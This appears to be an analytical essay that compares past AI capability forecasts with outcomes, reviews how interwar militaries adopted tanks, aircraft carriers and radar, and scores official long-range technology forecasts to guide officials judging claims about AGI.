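| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human within two years | True in some fields, not in general | Too bold |
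| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI ahead of many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | True of much written work, less so of whole jobs | Roughly right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | Too bold |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Fully autonomous coding in 2027 | Not yet due | None so far |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI finding "novel insights" in 2026 | Major open problems solved | Right |

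Superforecasters, who had the least to gain from AI, did worst. On the Olympiad question their Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). Across the tournament's four questions about AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. The four questions aren't independent, since faster general progress would raise AI's scores on all the tests together. Still, an outsider who had listened only to disinterested people would have been badly surprised by the results.

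Specialists haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier set of expert predictions about AI milestones and found six too early and six too late. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress on problems with checkable answers, and this pattern may not hold for other abilities.

The company leaders' record is better than Lindsay's argument would suggest, but it isn't good. Amodei's prediction about code was wrong for the software industry as a whole. He said in late 2025 that it had already come true inside Anthropic, but outsiders could not easily verify this. Musk was wrong about when AI would reach general ability, the milestone whose timing is hardest to predict.

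*AI 2027* is harder to score because its forecasters changed their dates. They had called 2027 only their "most likely" year, and Kokotajlo later moved his estimate back. After METR's assessment then came out, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the measured speed-up was several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is rough, because the scenario's figures described progress in algorithms while METR measured models' test scores. The scenario's boldest predictions, including superintelligence by the end of 2027, cannot be scored yet.

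It is also too early to judge Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", or a later forecast by an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Gizmodo, the panel gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. AI's progress in mathematics already looks something like that, but mathematical proofs are not evidence of how well AI will write novels.

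### Economic and military effects

Predictions about the economy have done worse than predictions about test scores. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was still far below that range in late 2026, though the forecast runs until 2030. Altman suggested that AI agents might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025, but there was little sign of that outside software.

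AI did affect the economy through construction. The analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that building AI infrastructure accounted for most American economic growth at the end of 2025. But that measures companies' spending on AI, not AI's output, and the spending would have counted as growth even if the data centers had later stood idle.

AI's economic effects lag behind its abilities, perhaps because companies have to reorganize before they gain much from it. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed how the Industrial Revolution required not only more horsepower but also changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities at around the same time.

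The strongest military predictions remain untested. Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI would bring a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage". In *AI 2027*, officials worry in the summer of 2027 that a six-month lead could leave an enemy "blind and defenseless". In the scenario, the Pentagon hires the leading AI company directly by late 2026, and the real Pentagon had signed contracts with several AI companies by May. So far, though, AI's known military effects are faster targeting and staff work, along with at least one dangerous false report.

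Success in mathematics is limited evidence about war. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. A general can't repeat a battle to test different plans, and the enemy will try to hide and deceive. The closest military equivalent is probably cyberattack, where an attempt to break software clearly succeeds or fails. An official could therefore accept that forecasters of AI progress have been too cautious and still doubt that AGI would decide wars.

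### Who changed their minds in 2026

According to the Limitless Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel once gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

Patel thinks AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want to understand, so a long list of solved problems is worth less to them than one deep new theory. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure whether a method works. A system that continuously combines and tests known ideas could therefore speed up AI research without producing any profound questions. Patel had argued publicly for a year and a half that weak learning held models back,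 so this claim somewhat weakened his own position.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites an opposing argument by the writer Ramez Naam, who said in September that runaway self-improvement was not imminent. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil said the evidence was too weak to expect AI to keep making itself much better on a fixed supply of chips. He gave about a 20% chance that such a process would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He works at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from excitement about AGI, but that evidently doesn't determine his forecast.

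Erdil's date is still much sooner than the thirty years in the title of his earlier interview, though the two may not refer to quite the same thing. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus also moved their estimate for the first general AI earlier, from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033 between 2021 and 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that supports a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise, because if they expect to move a date earlier, they should do it now. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that people were slow to absorb the evidence, although two moves could easily be chance. Kokotajlo has moved his forecast in both directions.

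If the danger is the one Erdil and Kokotajlo were discussing, an official should fund the $200 million team from the earlier example without waiting to decide which of them is right. The official should fund the $5 billion program, whose threshold was 25%, only if they trust Kokotajlo over Erdil.

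## Tanks, aircraft carriers and radar between the world wars

The 1920s and 1930s are a good test of whether defense institutions always act late, because several countries had access to the same technologies and conservative officers ran most of the armed forces involved. People who think these institutions are always late often cite the period, saying that cavalry officers held on to horses and admirals to battleships until Germany and Japan showed them what tanks and aircraft carriers could do. If conservatism guaranteed lateness, the forces run by conservative officers should all have been late.

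Their results varied widely. The British army may have erred by putting too much faith in tanks, while Britain's Air Ministry came upon radar within weeks of asking about a weapon that could not work.

### Britain's experimental tank force

The First World War left mixed evidence about tanks. Murray and Millett note in *Armored warfare* (2012), a chapter of their comparative study of military innovation between the wars, that tanks appeared in large numbers only near the end of the war. They helped win the battle of Amiens in August 1918, but after four days of fighting only a handful of the more than 400 that started were still fit for action.

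In 1927 the British army assembled the world's first fully mechanized combat brigade on Salisbury Plain. The tank's keenest supporters, Colonel J. F. C. Fuller and the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, thought fast tanks could win battles with little help from infantry or artillery. Other officers were hostile. Tank Archives' *Playing Catch Up* (2022) describes influential opponents of the force, and the Royal Armoured Corps' *The Creation of the RAC* reports that many senior officers at the War Office came from the cavalry and loved horses.

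The army broke up the force after its second season, which many later writers treated as a victory for supporters of horse cavalry. But the Secretary of State for War told Parliament that the force had "fulfilled its purpose" and that two new mechanized groups would extend the experiment (Hansard, 1928). He might have said this whatever the reason for the breakup, but the army did set up a permanent tank brigade in 1933.

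In *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021), the political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues, drawing on the army's exercises, that its mistake was too much faith in tanks. In 1927 the experimental force had to seize some high ground, but an ordinary infantry division marched through the night and got there first. In 1928 the same division, with some tanks and armored cars of its own, fought the force to a stalemate. In 1934 a larger mobile force had three days to break through and destroy the enemy's headquarters and supplies, but its opponents blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns and defeated it.

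These results were inconclusive, because the army had too little money for realistic trials and the director of the 1928 exercises had designed them to expose the force's weaknesses. Flags stood in for anti-tank guns, and Liddell Hart objected that flags were "cheap to provide and easy to wave" while real guns were expensive. But he treated every result as support for his theory. After the 1934 defeat, the Royal Tank Corps blamed the commander, and the army's leading tank officers grew more attached to the idea of tanks fighting alone. The last armored division the army designed before the war had one infantry battalion, while the later standard was four.

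The war in North Africa tested the idea. From early 1941 to June 1942, British tanks repeatedly charged German anti-tank guns without artillery to suppress them, and suffered terrible losses. The army did better after it returned to the methods of 1918. At the Second Battle of El Alamein in the autumn of 1942, massed artillery and infantry opened the way for the tanks. Kuo counts this recovery as evidence that the earlier doctrine had caused the losses. But by then the British also had about twice as many tanks as their enemy, including new American ones, so the change of method can't fully explain the recovery.

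Kuo thinks the British army gambled on tanks because it had a larger empire to defend and a shrinking budget, and tanks seemed to offer more fighting power for less money. The US Army was in a similar position when it embraced Future Combat Systems. Searle, in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, disputes the British part of this account. He finds British thinking about tanks coherent until 1935, when the army suppressed a training manual and chose to mechanize the cavalry instead of expanding the Tank Corps. If Searle is right, resistance to tanks did more harm than enthusiasm for them, but on either account the British army's early start was not enough.

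### How Germany, France and the United States used the tank

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, so it had none in the 1920s. More than 400 of its officers took part in a systematic study of the First World War. The army then practiced with dummy tanks and ran a secret tank school in the Soviet Union.

German officers were also willing to drop radical ideas that failed. Some wanted guerrillas to delay an invader, but the army never adopted the plan because guerrilla warfare did badly in exercises between 1927 and 1929. According to Kuo, the army had committed by 1932 to tanks that fought closely with infantry, artillery and engineers. This was mostly a faster version of the methods it had used in 1918. Conservative officers produced the most successful armored force of 1940, partly because they kept what had worked.

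Kuo argues that the German and British armies differed because Germany's faced a milder shortage. This is a weak point in the argument, because a German army of 100,000 men between France and Poland was also far too small for its task. Its shortage is easier to call mild in hindsight, because the army succeeded.

In May 1940, France had more tanks than Germany sent against it, and many had thicker armor. French doctrine called for a "methodical battle", in which senior commanders controlled each stage of an advance and tanks mostly moved at the pace of the infantry. This doctrine suited an army of reservists, many of whom had served for only a year, and it drew on a real lesson of the First World War, when hundreds of thousands of French soldiers had died in hasty attacks. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed a professional armored force. Generals did not want to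 split the army in two, and many politicians distrusted professional soldiers. The army formed light mechanized divisions in the 1930s, but it created its first heavy armored divisions only in January 1940, after Germany had conquered Poland and five months before France fell.

A RAND study lists the French army among forces that changed their basic methods to use the internal combustion engine, but "for fallacious reasons", so it was not simply inert. The study puts the British and American armies among those that acquired engines without rethinking how they fought, which is hard to reconcile with Kuo's account of British radicalism.

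In the United States, the law hindered the development of tank forces. The wartime tank force had existed to help infantry across trenches, so Congress gave tanks to the infantry in the National Defense Act of 1920. *Armor Combat Development 1917-1945* adds that the army could afford only one new tank model a year. The cavalry got around the law by calling its own tanks "combat cars". Adna Chaffee, a cavalry officer, built up a mechanized brigade, but John Herr, the head of the cavalry, refused to give up horse regiments to create more such units. Exercises in Louisiana in May 1940 showed how poorly the separate tank units worked together, and the news from France ended the argument. The army created a unified Armored Force that July, less than three weeks after France signed an armistice.

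The United States started later than France but suffered much less for it, because an ocean gave its army more than two years to prepare before its tanks met German ones in strength. According to The Signal (2025), the Naval War College scholar Matthew Tattar argues that being first with a new weapon matters less than people suppose, because rivals soon copy or counter it. That may be true of a long war, but France had no time to copy anything, so the harm from a late start depends on how long a country can survive its first defeats.

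### Carriers and the games at Newport

Navies accepted aircraft readily after 1918 because pilots could see where a battleship's shells were landing when its gunners could not. It was harder to judge whether aircraft could replace the guns.

The US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, used war games to study aircraft carriers. Its faculty wrote to pilots and the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics for real data and put the answers into the rules. The games suggested that a carrier, unlike a battleship, could not keep up continuous fire, because it launched its aircraft in a wave and then had to recover, refuel and rearm them. The side that got the most aircraft into the air first could therefore disable the enemy's carrier before it struck back (Van Tol, 1997, *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*).

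In 1925 Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the Bureau of Aeronautics, sent Captain Joseph Reeves from Newport to test this on the experimental carrier Langley. Reeves crowded the deck with aircraft and launched and landed them faster. Some experienced pilots thought the practice dangerous, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, but it worked and became the basis of all American carrier operations.

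The navy also held large annual exercises called Fleet Problems. In January 1929, Reeves took the new carrier Saratoga away from the main fleet and launched a surprise dawn attack on the Panama Canal. The umpires ruled that his aircraft had destroyed the locks but that the enemy sank the Saratoga later that day, so both sides of the argument could cite the exercise. In recollections published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a pilot credits these exercises, and not the college, for the navy's carrier tactics. Van Tol's account, in which games, experiments and exercises each improved the next, seems more convincing, since Reeves himself moved from the college to the fleet.

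Skeptics who changed their minds could also go too far. Admiral William Sims, the college's president, changed his after watching war games in 1921 and tests in which aircraft bombed old warships. *Carrier Evolution V* quotes him as having written by March 1922 that "the battleship is dead." He was roughly 20 years early. Bombs of the 1920s could rarely sink a battleship under way, and a slow torpedo plane had little chance against a ship's guns.

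The General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised on what to build, was more cautious. It warned against changing a navy's practice "upon mere theories as to the future development" of untried weapons. Its caution differed from the obstruction in the familiar story. The board was right about the aircraft of its day and revised its doubts as the evidence changed. It also kept paying for carriers as well as battleships, which left room for it to be wrong. In 1937 it opposed buying large numbers of carrier aircraft because designs were improving so fast that the planes would soon be obsolete.

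Britain had begun with a large lead. It had operated carriers during the war, but in 1918 it put almost all its military aircraft under the new Royal Air Force (RAF). Most naval pilots moved to the RAF, where an officer's career depended on believing in long-range bombing. Van Tol finds that this left the navy with no senior champions of carrier warfare and no good way to test ideas about it. The RAF opposed giving carriers more aircraft because those aircraft would have come out of its own share. The navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939.

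A rival service devoted to aviation did more to hold back British carriers than battleship admirals did. Britain's early start also worked against it. The navy built its first carriers before anyone knew what a carrier needed and could not afford to replace them, and their small capacity limited what officers could learn from them. The United States nearly repeated the mistake in 1927, when a board recommended five small carriers of a design that proved unsatisfactory.

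Japan had a strong reason to take aircraft seriously. A 1922 treaty limited its battleships to three-fifths of the American or British total, and aircraft could wear down a larger fleet before the main battle. British instructors helped train its first carrier pilots. From 1937, the war in China gave Japanese naval airmen combat experience that the Americans lacked. In 1941 Japan combined its carriers into a single striking force, but it also built the two largest battleships ever to sail.

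Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* contrasts the American and Japanese navies, which embraced carriers, with the British navy, which faltered. *Adopting the aircraft carrier* (2012), a chapter in Murray and Millett's study, sees smaller differences and concludes that all three navies underestimated air power at sea, the British most and the Japanese least. Even the Americans did little work in the 1930s on using several carriers together, and van Tol dates the mature carrier force to 1944. In hindsight, the US Navy was therefore late, but it was ready enough to recover when Japan attacked.

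### From a death ray to radar

In the early 1930s, rumors circulated of a "death ray" that could stop an engine or kill a pilot. Britain's Air Ministry offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards, according to the American Physical Society's *Sir Robert Watson-Watt*. In January 1935 a new committee on air defense, chaired by the scientist Henry Tizard, began looking for ways to stop German bombers. The ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its pilot.

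Watson-Watt gave the calculation to his assistant, Arnold Wilkins. To harm a pilot, the ray would have had to warm his body by about 2°C. *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999) puts the power required at about five gigawatts from a simple antenna, roughly 500,000 times the output of the BBC's powerful short-wave transmitter at Daventry. Focusing the beam would have reduced the power needed, but not to a level that engineers of the time could produce, and the ray would have endangered its operators more than the pilot.

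According to Purbeck Radar, Wilkins also volunteered that Post Office engineers had noticed aircraft disturbing their radio reception, and he suggested that reflected waves might reveal an aircraft's position. Watson-Watt asked him to work out how strong the reflection would be.

A metal wing about 25 meters across acts as an antenna for radio waves twice that length. The waves make a current flow in the wing, and the current sends out weaker waves. Wilkins had to calculate whether these weaker waves would be detectable at the ground. Radar Pages' *Oral History* says that no record of his working seems to survive, but Austin reconstructed it from the results that Watson-Watt reported. The example in the calculation is a bomber six kilometers up and six kilometers away.

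| Step in the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct distance from the transmitter to the bomber | 8.5 km |
| Field reaching the wings, for each ampere in the transmitting antenna | 14.1 millivolts per meter |
| Current in the wings, for each ampere | 1.54 milliamperes |
| Field returning to the ground, for each ampere | About 15 microvolts per meter |
| Field returning if the antenna carries 15 amperes, with allowance for losses | About 100 microvolts per meter |

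Ordinary receivers could already pick up a field of that strength. The result looked so good that Watson-Watt was "still nervous as to whether we have not got a factor of ten wrong", though he added that even an error of that size would not be fatal.

On 12 February 1935, Watson-Watt sent the ministry a draft memorandum that proposed measuring an aircraft's distance by sending out short pulses and timing their return. The plan required little new science. According to the UK Solar System Data Centre's *1935*, it combined two things his laboratory already did, measuring the height of electrically charged layers in the atmosphere and finding the direction of thunderstorms.

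Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran the RAF's research, was impressed but wanted a demonstration before he released any money. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* says the ministry proposed a grant of £10,000 on condition that the test succeeded. Wilkins suggested using the signal from Daventry so that they wouldn't have to build a transmitter.

On 26 February he and Watson-Watt waited in a field near Weedon with a receiver in a van, while a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the BBC's beam. They had adjusted the receiver to cancel the direct signal from the transmitter, so any movement on the screen would come from waves reflected by the aircraft. On the first pass the bomber flew too far east and nothing appeared, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th Anniversary of the Birth of British Radar* (2015). On later passes the trace rose and fell clearly, and the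 observers followed the aircraft out to about eight miles.

Dowding had insisted on proof. His doubt did no harm because he arranged a decisive test at once, and it took only two weeks and very little money. It also mattered that someone competent had examined the death ray properly, because an official who dismissed the idea out of hand would have been right about the ray but might have missed radar.

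Turning the result into a defense took longer. In 1936, before the radar stations were ready, RAF pilots at Biggin Hill began practicing how to intercept bombers using position reports radioed from the ground. In April 1939, four years after the test, the 20 stations of the Chain Home network began operating along the coast. American researchers had noticed aircraft reflecting radio waves in 1930, and Germany had excellent radar sets by 1939. Britain's advantage was a system that got the information to its fighters within minutes, and it was working just in time for the Battle of Britain in 1940.

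### "The bomber will always get through"

The same Air Ministry was wrong about its main weapon, the bomber. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, who had twice been prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He had some reason to think so, since fighters were not much faster than bombers and no one could see an attack coming in time to meet it.

The larger error was to overestimate the damage bombers would do once they arrived. In 1937 British planners extrapolated from a few raids on London in 1917 and 1918 and estimated that German bombing might kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war. German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. RAF leaders also overestimated their own bombers. In 1941 a civil servant studied aerial photographs and found that only about one in three of the crews who reported hitting their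 targets had come within five miles of them.

The RAF could have discovered much of this in peacetime by sending crews to find a blacked-out town at night. Van Tol suggests that it did not look harder because it had no tradition of experiment and could not risk starting one, since its existence as a separate service depended on promoting its vision of bombing. Although the RAF was a young organization with modern equipment, it resisted evidence as stubbornly as any cavalry regiment.

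The exaggerated fear did some good by pushing the government to look for a defense, a search that led to radar. But it also encouraged British leaders to avoid confronting Hitler in 1938, when they imagined London in ruins within weeks. An inflated threat is hard to defend as a useful alarm because nobody can choose which decisions it will influence.

### Civilians, career officers or honest tests

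Scholars disagree about why some of these institutions changed and others didn't. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (Posen, 2014), first published in 1984, argues that armed forces prefer familiar routines and seldom transform themselves. In Posen's account, civilians step in when they fear defeat, often with the help of an unorthodox officer. Stephen Rosen, whose *Winning the Next War* first appeared in 1991, thinks services can reform from within and are not doomed to "fight the last war". He argues that respected senior officers protect a new way of fighting by creating a path to promotion for younger officers who practice it. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* calls Posen's theory top-down and Rosen's bottom-up, although Rosen's also depends on admirals and generals.

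The development of American carriers fits Rosen's account well. Moffett stayed in his post from 1921 to 1933 and looked after his aviators' careers. But Congress also passed a law in the mid-1920s reserving command of carriers and naval air stations for aviators, and army general Billy Mitchell's public campaign to replace battleships with bombers put pressure on the navy to prove its case.

Posen's best evidence is British air defense. In 1937 Thomas Inskip, the civilian minister for defense coordination, made the RAF put fighters ahead of bombers against the air staff's wishes. Yet work on radar had begun two years earlier inside the Air Ministry, with the support of a serving officer.

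Neither theory explains the British tank force. The army's professional head backed it without much pressure from civilians, and the Royal Tank Corps gave its officers a career. The result was a confident group of specialists with a flawed doctrine. A path to promotion can keep a new idea alive, and a worried politician can force a service to adopt a new weapon, but neither makes the idea or weapon more likely to be right.

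In lectures on the period, Murray credits successful innovators with serious study tied to "rigorous and honest experimentation", a factor that separates good changes from bad ones more directly. Newport, the German exercises and Daventry fit this description, and the RAF's bombers do not. This test could be circular, because it is easy to call an experiment honest when its result proved right. The British tank exercises reduce that worry, since they revealed the danger from anti-tank guns but tank enthusiasts explained it away.

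The interwar record therefore gives an official weighing claims about AGI more guidance on whether to test them than on whether to be conservative. Many abilities of AI models can be tested as cheaply as Watson-Watt tested radio reflections from aircraft, though a few, such as winning a war, cannot.

### The inventions nobody remembers

All this evidence comes from a biased sample. Historians write about tanks, carriers and radar because they worked, so the officers who doubted them look foolish. Officers who doubted the death ray, which never worked, get much less attention.

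Scholars have the same problem. Kuo cites a review by Adam Grissom, who found that researchers study only reforms that made armed forces more effective. Rosen left out bad innovations because, after a long search, he found no clear case in the American military. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, suggests some candidates, including the "pentomic" divisions that the US Army designed in the 1950s for nuclear battlefields and soon abandoned. Future Combat Systems, which came after Rosen's book, would be another candidate.

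Suppose inventors bring an army 100 ideas, of which ten would work, and its officers resist 90% of the good ideas and 90% of the bad ones. The officers would be right in 81 of the 90 cases in which they resisted, even though they resisted good and bad ideas at the same rate. But a history of only the ten successes would find that officers had resisted nine of them, and readers would conclude that resistance is nearly always a mistake. A historian can tell whether officers used judgment or resisted out of habit only by also counting the ideas that failed.

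While Moffett was championing carriers, he also championed giant airships that would scout for the fleet and launch small planes in flight. In April 1933 he died with 72 others when one of these airships, the Akron, crashed in a storm off New Jersey. The navy lost the Akron's sister ship two years later and gave up on the idea. An admiral listening to Moffett in 1925 would have heard equal conviction about the two ideas, and would have had to try both to learn that carriers would work and airships wouldn't.

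## How accurate official long-range technology forecasts have been

Officials have to rely on forecasts when a technology is too immature to test, and their doubt about AGI deserves more weight if their past forecasts were accurate. Government and defense forecasters have often named technologies that did arrive, but they have been poor at predicting when. Hardly anyone has checked the accuracy of their predictions that something would not happen, the kind of forecast that doubt about AGI most resembles.

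In 1937 the US National Resources Committee, a civilian planning body, published a study of coming inventions. Time's *Whither Technology?* describes a 450,000-word document directed by the sociologist William Ogburn. The study picked out television, plastics, air conditioning, synthetic rubber and the mechanical cotton picker, which all became important, and gasoline made from coal, which never did in the United States. Critics have faulted it for missing nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar and computers. Some of these omissions are easy to excuse, since nobody discovered nuclear fission until December 1938 and radar was a military secret. But Ogburn's team worked mainly from inventions that already existed in some form, so they were bound to miss anything that came from a new discovery.

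### Vannevar Bush and the long-range missile

In late 1944 General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán what science would make possible in air war. Von Kármán's report, *Toward New Horizons*, was ready in December 1945. He expected supersonic aircraft, missiles that found their own targets and unmanned weapons with a range of several thousand miles. All three arrived within about 15 years. His team also took nuclear-powered aircraft seriously, and the United States spent about $1 billion on them before giving up in 1961.

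That same month Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket accurate enough to hit a city would be "impossible for many years". He wanted the public to leave such weapons out of their thinking.

Bush had good grounds for doubt. The best rocket of the war, Germany's V-2, carried about a ton for 200 miles and often missed by several miles. An atomic bomb weighed more than four tons, and the United States had too few to waste one on a miss. The hydrogen bomb was first tested in 1952, and by early 1954 American scientists expected hydrogen warheads light enough for a missile and powerful enough to destroy a city even if they missed by a few miles. The Air Force had cancelled a long-range ballistic missile project in 1947, but in March 1954 it made one a high priority. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental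 missile in August 1957, and the United States flew one over its full range 15 months later.

Almost 12 years passed between Bush's testimony and the Soviet test, so he was arguably right about "many years". His advice was worse than his forecast, because missiles take years to develop and a country that ignored them until they were clearly possible would start late. The United States did recover, since the Soviets had only four such missiles in mid-1961. Bush's doubt would have been more useful if he had tied it to the weight of the bomb, because officials would then have known when to reconsider.

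### RAND's panels and later official forecasts

Experts who discuss the future in person may defer to whoever is most senior or most persuasive. RAND developed the Delphi method to address weaknesses in such panels, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The best-known early use is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They sent four rounds of questionnaires to six panels and got answers from 82 people, about half of whom worked or consulted for RAND. After each round, the panelists saw a summary of everyone's answers, and those who disagreed with the majority could give their reasons.

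The process produced agreement, but not always for good reasons. Gordon and Helmer asked the panel when people would widely use drugs to change their personalities. The median answer was 2050 at first, 2000 in the next round and 1983 in the last. Between rounds, Gordon and Helmer had made the wording more precise and the panel's membership had changed, so they could not tell how much the panelists had persuaded one another.

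The panels correctly expected communications satellites and organ transplants by 1984. They wrongly expected a permanent base on the Moon, crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and quite effective defenses against intercontinental missiles. Gordon and Helmer warned that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

Later official forecasts are harder to judge. In *STAR 21* (1992), the National Research Council advised the Army to prioritize robot vehicles and aircraft for scouting, munitions that find their own targets, and electric drive for combat vehicles. Drones and guided munitions are now widely used in Ukraine, but tanks still run on diesel or jet fuel. No one seems to have published an assessment of the study's accuracy.

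The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government, began its *Global Trends* series in 1997. The 2021 edition, which looked ahead to 2040, is the most prominent official American forecast to mention AGI. It predicted that AI would become mainstream and said AGI might one day match or exceed human understanding, but it gave no date or probability for AGI, so that forecast cannot be scored. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence closed the office that wrote the series.

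### How graders decide that a forecast came true

The RAND study predicted, among other things, "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" for 2000. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asks what would count as one, and whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would qualify. A generous grader could accept IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997.

The panel's own list is much more exact, describing a machine that understands standard IQ tests printed in English and scores above 150. Language models began to answer such tests well only in the 2020s, so the forecast as worded was a miss, at least two decades early. A reader who saw only the vague summary could still count it as a hit.

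Vague wording can also confuse careful graders. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, mentions a RAND panel's prediction that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The prediction puzzled her team because the bazooka dated from 1942. The panel's list shows that the panel meant a cheap weapon firing silent plastic projectiles.

Mullins worked at the Tauri Group, later called Bryce, which had earlier scored technology forecasts for the Pentagon. New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that analysts in the Pentagon study took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. Fye and colleagues (2013) published results from this work in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They found that forecasts in government documents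 needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often.

In these studies, a forecast succeeds if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1964 for 1984 has a length of 20 years, so the event has to happen between 1978 and 1990. For the 2018 study, Mullins applied this rule to long-range forecasts on many subjects. She could check 435 of them, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. NASA's two space forecasts from the 1970s did better, with 34 of 65 predictions succeeding, perhaps partly because NASA could influence what it was predicting. In the RAND study, 11 of 61 succeeded. Her team could check only one forecast from the 2000 edition of *Global Trends*, and it was wrong.

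The rule is a strict test for RAND's panels because their dates marked the year by which they gave an event a 50% chance of happening. Even if the panelists had been perfectly calibrated, about half the events would have come after those dates, some of them much later.

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist formerly at RAND, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade, and about 45% passed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that Kahn and Wiener had expected 90% to 95% of them to come true. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance,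 their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every forecast a 50% chance. Cheap and effective missile defense was among the four worst-rated predictions.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest accuracy ratings for long-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020, and ten senior Army scientists graded them.

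| Scoring | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 37% |
| Albright | 100 from 1967 for the year 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

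Part of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the grading. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology if it existed in any country, even if no army depended on it. Seven of eight expert graders gave at least 0.7 out of 1 to the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Kott and Perconti also did not penalize forecasts when the technology arrived much earlier than predicted.

The success rate for the same 81 forecasts also depends on how partial successes are counted. If a forecast must score above 0.5 to count as a success, the rate is 73%, and if exactly 0.5 is enough, it is 81%. Kott and Perconti also count forecasts that pointed to a promising line of research, whether or not the weapon exists, which brings the rate to 89%. Lenient counting therefore raises the rate by as much as 16 percentage points. Nobody seems to have graded one set of forecasts under both this rule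 and the 30% rule, so it is impossible to say how much of the remaining gap comes from grading and how much from easier forecasts.

The 76% is not really an official record either, because only one of the sources, a project called Army After Next, was the Army's own. The others include a novel, a magazine article and a think-tank scholar's book. Army After Next imagined an aircraft that would carry a light combat vehicle and its crew more than 1,500 kilometers, much like the one the Army assumed in its war games before Future Combat Systems, but no army has such an aircraft. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, which may have turned some careful statements into errors. Both worked at the Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are good enough to guide research spending.

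### The errors that recur

Forecasters are usually better at predicting what will arrive than when. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate about timing. Network-centric warfare followed this pattern. Armies did link their sensors to their weapons, but more than a decade later than the US Army needed.

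Mullins also found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert forecasts. This difference may be due more to the subjects than to the methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, while half of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of city and rural populations, which change slowly. Mullins also concludes that every method beat random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time, but her test checked only whether a method did worse than guessing. The experts' success rate was lower than that of guessing, and although the gap was small enough to be chance, it doesn't show that they did better. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find the guessing baseline convincing.

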